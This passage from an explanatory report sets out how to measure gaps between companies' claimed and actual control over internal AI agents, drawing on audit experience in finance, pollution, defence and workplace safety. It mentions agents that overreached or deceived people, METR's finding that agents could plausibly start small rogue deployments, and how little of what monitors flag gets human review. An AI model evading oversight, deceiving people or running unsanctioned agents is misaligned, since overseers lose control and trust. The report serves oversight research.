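| Our reviewers catch 90% of dangerous requests | What a reviewer must do to "catch" one |
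| We stop a misbehaving agent within five minutes 95% of the time | When the clock starts, and what counts as stopped |
| We can reconstruct 60% of agents' actions from logs | Which facts the logs must supply |

The claim about stopping is the percentage of stops that meet the deadline, so a positive gap always means that the company claimed too much. If the claim were a time instead, a company that claimed five minutes and took eight in the test would have a gap of −3 minutes, which would wrongly suggest that it had underestimated its control.

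The company should also decide in advance how many tests to run and what counts as a failure. Otherwise, a team that dislikes its result can run ten more tests, or decide that two of the requests it missed weren't dangerous. Whoever does the measuring shouldn't report to the manager who made the claim.

### Counting the agents

To check the register, an independent team can search for agents in network traffic, login records and bills from model suppliers. Suppose the register lists 120 agents, the team finds 150, and 90 are on both lists. The company now knows of 180 agents (120 + 150 − 90), but some agents may be on neither list.

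Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake, gives an estimate of the total. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Here the register is the first catch and the scan is the second. The register lists 90 of the 150 agents that the scan found, or 60%. If the scan finds registered and unregistered agents equally well, the register should list about 60% of all agents, so:

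total = registered × found by scan ÷ on both lists = 120 × 150 ÷ 90 = 200

About 20 agents are therefore probably on neither list. If n₁ is the number registered, n₂ the number the scan found and m the number on both, the standard error of the total is roughly

√(n₁ × n₂ × (n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) ÷ m³) = 6.7

That gives a 95% interval of about 187 to 213 agents, so the register covers between 56% and 64% of them. Measured against the claimed 95%, the control gap is 35 percentage points, with an interval of 31 to 39.

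This interval accounts only for random variation. It will be misleading if the lists depend on each other, as they do when agents that are easy to register are also easy to find. In the next table, half of the company's agents run on its official platform and staff set up the other half elsewhere.

| | Registered | Found by scan | On both lists | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the official platform | 110 | 120 | 88 | 150 |
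| Set up elsewhere | 10 | 30 | 2 | 150 |
| All agents | 120 | 150 | 90 | 300 |

The formula gives the right answer for each group, since 110 × 120 ÷ 88 and 10 × 30 ÷ 2 both equal 150. For the bottom row, it gives 200, but the true total is 300. The register therefore covers 40% of agents, not 60%, so the real control gap is 55 points. Estimating each group separately would fix this, although an estimate based on two shared agents is very rough.

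Dependence between the two lists can also make the estimate too high. This happens if the team searches mostly in departments that rarely register anything, because too few agents will then be on both lists. The estimate will also be too high if an agent has different names on the two lists and nobody matches them. Staff might also add the scan's discoveries to the register before anyone compares the two, which would make the register look almost complete. The company should therefore save a copy of the register before the scan starts.

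Registered agents are usually easier to find, so underestimating the total is probably the more common error. Unless the company has reason to think otherwise, it should treat 200 as a low estimate of its agents and 60% as a high estimate of the register's coverage.

### Testing the reviewers

The company first needs to know what share of risky actions go through a check. The tester should sample risky actions from the systems that agents changed, such as the payments ledger, because the approval log leaves out every action that skipped approval. If 110 of 200 sampled actions went through a check, the estimated share is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 62%.

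A seeded test then measures how many dangerous requests the reviewers catch. As in Anthropic's study of approval prompts, nothing harmful should run even if a reviewer approves it. Suppose the company claimed that reviewers catch 90% of dangerous requests, but they catch only 18 of 30, or 60%, in the test. The exact 95% interval for the true catch rate is about 41% to 77%. At a true rate of 41%, reviewers would catch 18 or more only 2.5% of the time, and at 77% they would catch 18 or fewer equally rarely.

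The control gap is 30 points, with an interval of 13 to 49. Thirty tests are plenty to refute the claim of 90%, because reviewers who were that good would do this badly in only about one of every 65,000 sets of thirty. But thirty are too few to show whether the reviewers catch half of dangerous requests or three quarters. If they caught 180 out of 300, the interval for their catch rate would narrow to about 54% to 66%. If the company had claimed 70%, the same thirty tests would give a gap of 10 points, with an interval of −7 to 29, which would not refute the claim.

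These intervals assume that the tests are independent. If all 30 requests go to three people, one careless reviewer can decide a third of the result, so the tester should spread them over many reviewers and shifts. The tester should also include harmless requests that look alarming, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every dangerous request but make the agent useless.

Too many seeded requests would change the work they are supposed to measure. If reviewers normally see 10 dangerous requests a month among 10,000, adding 30 in one month would make such requests four times as common and might keep the reviewers unusually alert. Spreading the 30 over six months would add only five a month, an increase of half.

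### Timing a stop

Many companies say they can halt an agent immediately, and an unannounced drill can show whether they can. The tester starts a harmless agent that appears to go wrong, for example by copying dummy files into a forbidden folder. The tester then records how long after the first forbidden action someone notices, someone decides to stop the agent, and the agent stops. A company that says it can stop an agent in five minutes may have counted only from the decision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes that outside evaluators check whether flagged agent activity reaches the right reviewers quickly enough to prevent harm.

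Suppose the tester runs 12 drills at random hours, including nights and weekends. Staff stop 11 of the agents, after 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15, 22 and 41 minutes, but nobody stops the other one within an hour. The median time is 8 minutes however long the unfinished drill would have taken, whereas an average would have to leave that drill out or invent a time for it. Staff meet the five-minute deadline in four of the 12 drills, or 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 65%. Even so few drills are enough to reject a claim that staff meet the deadline 95% of the time.

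The drill should continue after the agent's window closes. The tester should check whether the agent's credentials still work and look for scheduled tasks or other agents that it started, since those tasks and agents could continue the work.

### Reconstructing what agents did

To test the logs, the tester draws a random sample of changes that agents made and asks an outsider to establish from the records which agent made each change, on whose instruction, who or what allowed it, and what the data looked like before. Suppose the outsider can do this for 72 of 100 changes, and the company claimed 60%. The gap is then −12 points, with an interval of −21 to −2, which means the logs are better than the company claimed.

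A simple random sample may contain few of the actions that matter most. If agents made 9,000 edits to notes and 1,000 payments, a sample of 100 would include only about ten payments. The tester could instead sample 50 of each. If the outsider can explain 45 of the edits (90%) and 30 of the payments (60%), the estimated rate for all actions is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. The company should report the 60% as well, because an unexplained payment is more serious than an unexplained edit.

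Reading agents' records can take much longer than planned. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits. A sample of 100 changes should cost far less, but a company may want to review ten of them before it commits to a deadline.

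### Reporting the result

The invented company's results fit in one table.

| Quantity | Claimed | Measured | Control gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the register | 95% | 60% | 35 (31 to 39) |
| Risky actions reviewed | 80% | 55% | 25 (18 to 32) |
| Dangerous requests caught | 90% | 60% | 30 (13 to 49) |
| Agents stopped within five minutes | 95% | 33% | 62 (30 to 85) |
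| Actions reconstructed from logs | 60% | 72% | −12 (−21 to −2) |

The company shouldn't report the average gap of 28 points, because good logs can offset slow stops in an average. Multiplying the first four rows, as in the four-link chain, is more informative. The company's claims imply that it stops 65% of bad actions, while the measurements imply about 7%. That comparison holds only if each figure describes the right cases and five minutes is soon enough to prevent the harm.

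### What hospitals learned from counting clean hands

People often behave better when they know someone is testing them, and research on hand hygiene shows how large the effect can be. Hospitals want staff to clean their hands at set moments, such as before touching a patient. Researchers have measured compliance by asking staff, watching them and counting electronically, and the results differ widely.

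Staff tend to give the highest estimates of their own compliance. *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?* compared the estimates of surgical staff at six German hospitals with what observers saw on ward rounds. After contact with a patient's surroundings, physicians overestimated their compliance by 15.5 percentage points and nurses by 9.6. Before a task that must stay free of germs, physicians overestimated it by 61.7 points and nurses by 37.2. Observers saw nurses comply more often than physicians on most of the five occasions studied, but the two groups gave similar estimates for most of them, so a hospital that relied on self-reports would have missed the difference.

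The overestimates were largest where observed compliance was lowest. This is partly arithmetic, as with the differences between ranks in US hospitals, because staff gave high estimates for most occasions. When the researchers divided each overestimate by the largest one possible, the relationship weakened and could have been due to chance. A company that claims "over 90%" for all its controls will also have its widest gap at its weakest control, so it should test each control separately.

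Observers' figures can also be too high. For *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (2022), Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues fitted two intensive care rooms in São Paulo with sensors that detected contact with patients and use of hand rub.

| Who counted | Was a human observer present? | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | Yes | 64.7% |
| Sensors | Yes | 70.6% |
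| Sensors | No | 40.3% |

A hospital that reported the observers' 64.7% would have overstated its usual compliance by 24 points without anybody lying. Casaroto and colleagues attribute the drop to the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to change their behaviour when watched. The sensors and the observers roughly agreed when both counted, so faulty sensors probably don't explain the whole drop. But the equipment often broke down during validation. The observers also watched for at most 15 minutes a day, so the periods they saw may have been unusual. They were off-duty doctors in uniform, and as far as the observers knew, staff never learned what they were doing. Either a colleague's presence was enough to change behaviour, or something besides observation caused part of the drop.

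Other studies also found that hospital staff cleaned their hands more when they were openly observed. According to *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, open observation gave compliance rates 7 to 16 percentage points higher than secret observation in studies before 2009, and 30 to 34 points higher in later ones. *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance* (2015) compared 48 two-hour audits in an intensive care unit with electronic counts from hand-rub dispensers. Staff cleaned their hands 21 times an hour when auditors were there and 8 times when they weren't. Those are counts rather than compliance rates, so part of the difference could reflect busier hours.

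Some hospital staff think their official compliance figures are too high. In an undated survey described by Infection Control Today, 61% of respondents said their hospital reported compliance of at least 81% from direct observation, but only 24% thought the true rate was above 81%. At least 37% of respondents worked at hospitals that reported a figure they did not believe. The hospitals may simply have followed the standard method, since many experts consider direct observation the best available.

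Self-reports aren't always inflated. Larson, Aiello and Cimiotti (2004), in *Assessing Nurses' Hand Hygiene Practices by Direct Observation or Self-Report*, asked 119 nursing staff in two neonatal units to record their hand hygiene on a diary card for one shift a month. The staff and the observers recorded similar numbers of hand cleanings per hour. Recording events during a shift may be more accurate than estimating a percentage from memory, though the diary and the observer may both have reminded people to clean their hands. A company that can't run a seeded test could ask reviewers to keep a similar tally of the requests they read in full.

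An announced audit of the people who review AI agents' work probably shows the best they can do, because they know they are being watched. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists ways to limit this effect, including shorter observation periods, letting staff get used to observers, and comparing open observation with secret observation or automatic counts. A company could announce its seeded tests in some weeks but not others, and use the difference to estimate how much announced audits inflate its results. This needn't take long, since *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, which used Wi-Fi-enabled dispensers, found that ten observation periods over five weeks were enough for a statistically significant result. To be fair to reviewers, the company should tell them that it runs tests throughout the year, but not when.

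### Test cases, rare disasters and incident counts

A catch rate depends on how hard the test cases are. Suppose 20 of the 30 seeded requests were obvious and 10 were subtle, and reviewers caught 17 of the obvious ones (85%) and one of the subtle ones (10%). If four fifths of real dangerous requests are obvious, the reviewers catch about 70% of them. If only half are obvious, they catch about 48%. The company should report the two rates separately, so that readers can weight them by their own estimate of how many real requests are obvious.

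Using past incidents as test cases makes the test more realistic, but it favours dangers that somebody noticed. The tester can add cases from other companies and from specialists who attack systems for a living. The tester can also mix seeded requests with real ones and ask a few experienced reviewers to identify which are seeded. If these reviewers do much better than chance, the reviewers in the test may also have recognised the seeded requests.

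A small random sample, like a short clean record, will usually miss rare, severe failures. A seeded test, which creates the dangerous situation on purpose, measures how well people respond but not how often the situation arises. A company can know that its reviewers catch 60% of attempts to delete a database without knowing whether to expect one attempt a year or fifty.

Seeded tests can also help correct incident counts, which rise when detection improves. Suppose a company records 30 harmful actions one year and 42 the next. If it detected 30% of seeded harmful actions in the first year and 70% in the second, the true numbers were probably about 100 (30 ÷ 0.3) and 60 (42 ÷ 0.7), a fall of 40%. The correction works only if the company detects seeded and real harm about equally well.

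### METR's assessment of four AI companies

Few companies have let outsiders examine how they use agents internally. The broadest such examination so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast AI was improving, and how staff used and monitored it. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts could appear in the public one.

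METR used evidence beyond what the companies told it. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's, and eight open-ended challenges, which range from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not make it highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is an expert judgement about the worst case, so it can't replace a timed drill, but it covers large-scale failures that no company would stage for a test.

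According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, the report also documents 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived people or did both. The incidents came from public documents, companies' private disclosures and METR's own tests. They show that such behaviour happens, but they don't measure how often.

Secure AI Now reports that METR was not aware of any company with strict requirements for human oversight of agents' actions. Later figures suggest that people review few of the agents' runs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' runs for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand,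 people review at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

The companies disclosed these small shares themselves, so the shares are not control gaps. Fifty well-chosen transcripts may also be more useful than 5,000 random ones. But the figures show why a claim about review must specify whether people or software review the transcripts. A company whose software checks every transcript could truthfully say it reviews 100% of agent activity, and a customer might assume that people read it all.

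The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw before it approved the release of its information, and outsiders would never know it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

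Companies that withdraw unannounced would seriously distort a study of control gaps. Suppose five companies have gaps of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points, and the two worst withdraw. The published average would be 20 points instead of 30, and readers would have no reason to suspect it. Publishing the list of participants before the work starts would prevent this, though fewer companies might agree to join. METR's report assesses risk and does not compare numerical claims with measurements. A future assessment could ask each company for its figures at the start, which would be much easier than negotiating access.

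Two of METR's later projects show that greater access doesn't always let the public see more evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

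METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October 2026, which may be the Anthropic assessment published on 5 November. That assessment covers only Anthropic and addresses how much AI is speeding up AI research. As of 5 December 2026, no second report on all four companies appeared to be public.

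## What independent inspection changed in other sectors

The AI companies that METR examined had volunteered, and any of them could have pulled out. Governments often require factories, listed companies and defence contractors to accept outside checks. Researchers who measured the effects of some of those checks found that outside inspectors did not always report honestly, especially when the company under inspection chose and paid them.

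### Audits of financial controls

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Section 404 requires the managers of listed companies to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. These are checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that nobody may both approve a payment and record it. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. A company may not call its controls effective if they have a material weakness, which is a flaw serious enough to let a major error through.

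When a company restates its accounts, it admits that the original figures were wrong, so researchers can look up what it had said about its controls. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied restating companies whose controls had been weak when they issued the original figures. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness. The others had called their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness fell over the years studied.

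Rice and Weber looked only at companies whose controls had failed, so the two-thirds figure is not the share of all clean reports that are false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have weak controls and 32 of them say so. If the other 900 correctly report that their controls work, 68 of the 968 clean reports (7%) are false. An investor who initially saw a 10% chance that a company had weak controls should lower that estimate only to 7% after reading its clean report.

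A report of a weakness is more informative. In a study of 14,000 auditors' opinions, such reports came before almost 30% of the frauds that surfaced in the next three years, according to Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud*. However, few of the reports were followed by a fraud.

Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor a lot for non-audit services. Companies were more likely to report weaknesses if their auditors put in more effort, or if the auditor or management had recently changed. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people report fewer problems when a bad report would cost them money or embarrass them.

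Companies risked little by filing a false report. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 (20%) had reported weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News. A summary from the American Accounting Association says the researchers found no evidence that anyone enforced section 404, even in cases that looked intentional. Companies that had reported their weaknesses were more likely to be penalized, possibly because an earlier report proves the managers knew of the problem. A lawyer who worries about putting an AI agent's failed test on record has the same concern.

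### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to get honest reports comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times and measures air and water pollutants. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

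Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

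Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work, whatever they reported.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Such a repeat is called a back-check, a second, independent measurement of a sample of what an inspector has reported.
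- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors who came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 and the next quarter 40,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. They had even reported some very clean plants as barely compliant, presumably because making up a passable number was cheaper than taking a real measurement.

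The next table covers all the main pollutants. Its last column shows a control gap in the same sense as for AI agents, because the auditor and the back-checker measured the same pollutant at the same place.

| | Within the limit, by auditors' reports | Within the limit, by back-checks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 |

The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Lying may not explain all of the original gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have run their cleaning equipment that day and switched it off afterwards. But that wouldn't explain why so many readings were just under the limit, and plants under the new system also knew their audit dates.

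Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest or more skilled auditors. The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but nobody had assigned it at random.

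About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

The dirtiest plants cleaned up the most, so average pollution could fall without more plants complying. The regulator rarely ordered a plant to close or cut off its power for going slightly over the limit, but it took or threatened one of these steps in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to accurate reports only where those reports could lead to a serious penalty.

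### Cybersecurity at defence contractors

US defence contractors have to protect sensitive unclassified information. For most of it, they must meet 110 security requirements, and for years the government largely took their word that they did. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general checked a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently use required protections such as multifactor authentication. The group was not a random sample, so its results can't show how many contractors overstated their security.

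The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which had three levels by 2025. According to SecurityWeek, contractors with basic information would assess themselves, many of those with more sensitive information would need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor, and government staff would assess those most at risk from advanced attackers. Self-assessments became a condition of contracts in November 2025, and outside certification was due to follow a year later.

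On 13 July 2026 the department, by then called the Department of War, suspended the requirement for outside assessments before it could take effect. It kept the self-assessments and some assessments by government staff. The department said it wanted to keep small companies in the defence industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, mentions prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors.

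SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. The cost of compliance is different from the cost of inspection, because contractors already had to meet the 110 requirements whether or not anyone checked. If they had all met them, the new rule would only have required them to prepare for an assessment and pay the assessor. Any part of the $7 billion that would pay for missing protections indicates how far some contractors were from meeting the terms of their contracts.

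The department then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), but many respondents would have had to pay for outside certification, so their support is weak evidence about whether it was worthwhile. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a system that relies less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

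We therefore can't yet tell from CMMC whether mandatory outside certification makes contractors more secure. But if the department chose 200 contractors at random for its own assessments, it could estimate the share that meets every requirement to within about 7 percentage points, and compare that with the share that claims to. This would cost far less than certifying every contractor, and would show whether doing so is worth it.

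### Random safety inspections

In workplace safety, researchers could measure harm directly. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. This allowed Levine and his colleagues Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson to compare 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator could have picked but didn't. Levine described the study to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012).

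Levine and his co-authors measured injuries using workers' compensation claims, since an inspection gives nobody a reason to file more of them. They avoided the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so an inspection can make injuries seem to rise. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

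Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years. Levine estimates that an inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over that time, mostly in indirect costs such as lost production. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove firms out of business. Their estimate of the effect on sales was too rough to rule out an 8% fall.

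The causal evidence is good but not conclusive. A review for the U.S. Department of Labor rated it moderate, the highest rating the review gave any study of safety inspections. The study also covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees in one state.

A larger trial found a smaller effect. Between 2001 and 2010, the federal regulator used a lottery to decide which of 13,251 of the most dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) by about 4% over about four years. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The 4% estimate is probably too low, because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which made the two groups more alike.

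*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that inspections under the same federal programme reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, which is about $1,400 per serious injury avoided. Using the lower estimate of 0.8 injuries per inspection, the cost was about $4,250 per injury avoided. Both costs seem low, though they exclude what employers spent on fixing hazards.

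Johnson and colleagues also calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good instead of selecting at random. But without random selection, the researchers would not have known how much good inspections did or where. A company with 500 AI agents could use both methods. It could inspect 30 at random to estimate how well it controls its agents overall, and choose another 30 because they can move money or delete data.

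### What the better inspections had in common

| Inspection | Who chose and paid the inspector | Effect on reports | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US financial controls | The company | Most companies with weak controls still reported none | Not measured by Rice and Weber |
| Gujarat, new system | A lottery and a central pool | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% | Pollution fell, with no reliable rise in compliance |
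| Defence certification | The contractor | Suspended before it became mandatory | Unknown |
| California safety | The state | Not measured | 9.4% fewer injuries |

Only the Gujarat experiment tested whether the inspector's independence matters. The safety studies compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, so a private inspector paid by the employer might have done as well, although the Gujarat results make that doubtful. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every outside audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

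Back-checks can keep auditors honest even at a low rate. If an auditor fakes ten readings and each has a 20% chance of being back-checked, the chance that at least one gets checked is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With a single faked reading, it is only 20%. Back-checks work best against people who cheat often, and they work only if those who get caught face consequences. They might fail over time if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors, which Duflo and colleagues could not rule out after two years.

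Even if an auditor honestly tells the regulator which plants are dirty, the plants have little reason to change unless someone acts on the report. In the US financial system, the penalties may even have encouraged the wrong behavior. Before a company starts inspecting its AI agents, it should decide what happens after a bad result. For instance, an agent could lose access to payments until it passes another test. The company should also ensure that managers who report a fault fare better than those who hide one.

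### Cost, paperwork and skill

The researchers estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they call these estimates far from definitive. The dispute over CMMC shows that an inspection scheme can still fail because of cost, particularly if every small firm has to pay for a full assessment. Companies could instead share the cost of inspecting a random sample. If 1,000 companies each paid $1,000 into a pool, it could fund fifty inspections at $20,000 each. Each company would then face a 5% chance of inspection, which may be too low to deter false claims unless the penalty is large.

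Critics such as Power argue that audits reward good paperwork. Requiring measurements doesn't solve this on its own. In Gujarat, auditors were supposed to measure emissions but made up many of the numbers. A seeded test of an AI agent's reviewers could be unreliable too, since a consultant who wants to be hired again could choose 30 obvious requests and report a catch rate of 90%. To detect this, someone else would have to repeat part of the test with different requests.

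In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more accurately once their incentives changed, so a lack of skill was not the main problem. Skill could be a bigger problem with AI agents, because few people know how to design a dangerous request that is realistic but harmless, whereas particulates have a standard method of measurement and a legal limit. CMMC has a shortage of assessors even though it checks a fixed list of requirements, which suggests that a scheme for agents would also struggle to find enough qualified people. Such a scheme could start with measures that need less judgement, such as the share of agents on the register or the time it takes to stop one.

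Inspections may also improve reports more than they reduce harm. In Gujarat, false reports fell by four fifths while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. More accurate reports are still useful to a customer deciding whether to let a supplier's agent into its systems. But a company that wants fewer incidents should also measure incidents, preferably using records that the inspection doesn't affect, as the California study did with compensation claims.

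Inspections of agents may also go out of date sooner. The effects of California's inspections lasted five years or more, perhaps because a guard on a machine tends to stay in place. An agent can change within a month, so a yearly certificate would have the same weakness Davies sees in CMMC.

### Audits and certificates for AI

Most AI certificates of 2025 and 2026 come from a certifier that the company hires and pays, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, works this way. The accredited certifier checks how the company manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and division of responsibility, so a certified company's reviewers could still miss most dangerous requests.

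AIUC-1, a 2025 standard for AI agents, is closer to what is needed because it requires technical tests of the agent as well as a review of documents. But the company still pays for its own certification. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers assess their own systems' compliance for most of the high-risk uses the law lists. This resembles the self-assessment US defence contractors have gone back to.

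AI companies also choose and pay the testers when they commission studies, as Anthropic did for its study of approval prompts. METR's examination of four AI companies was more independent, but it was voluntary and had no set penalty for a bad finding.

| Condition | ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 | METR's four-company report |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider does the checking | Yes | Yes |
| The company can't choose whether to take part | No | No |
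| The inspector's pay doesn't depend on the company's choice of inspector | No | Not a certificate that companies shop for |
| A bad result has a set consequence | Loss of the certificate | No |

None of these schemes assigns inspectors at random. An insurer, a regulator or a group of large customers could set up one that does. It could collect a fee from every company that wants a certificate and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests.

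The scheme would have to allow for chance when judging testers. Suppose a company's reviewers really catch 60% of dangerous requests, and two honest teams each test them with 30 requests. The two results will often differ by 10 points or more, and the 95% margin on the difference is about 25 points, so punishing a tester for one mismatch would be unfair. If the differences are averaged over ten companies, the margin shrinks to about 8 points, and a tester whose results are 20 points too high on average would stand out. Gujarat's pay formula similarly averaged each auditor's errors over several pollutants.

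It will also be hard to tell whether certificates reduce harm. Levine warned Congress about this problem in a US programme that recognizes workplaces for good safety. Its members have fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but only workplaces with below-average injuries can join or stay in. Even if the programme's methods had no effect, some applicants' injuries would fall by luck, and only those applicants would become members. Companies with certified AI agents may likewise have fewer incidents because careful companies apply and careless ones fail. If more companies apply than the testers can handle in the first year, the scheme could choose which to test by lottery, then compare incidents at those companies with incidents at the ones still waiting.

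## What reporting and feedback changed in aviation and hospitals

Workers see a workplace's problems every day, while outside inspectors visit a few times a year at most. Airlines, factories and hospitals have tried several ways of getting what workers know to managers. Some worked well, but one popular method, sending executives to visit hospital wards, left nurses slightly more pessimistic on average.

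### Confidential reports from pilots

In October 1974, United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed a TWA crash that December, but United shared what it learned only within the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year and promised not to use reports against the people who filed them. Pilots and others in aviation didn't fully trust a regulator that could punish them, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to take over. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

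Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed commercial pilot, describes one of his own reports in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026). A controller in California had told him to remain clear of controlled airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the message. He thought he was cleared to enter and flew through a corner of the airspace. The mistake had no consequences, but it could have caused a collision on a busier day.

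Pilots have a good reason to file such reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over a reported violation if it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The pilot must also file within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report.

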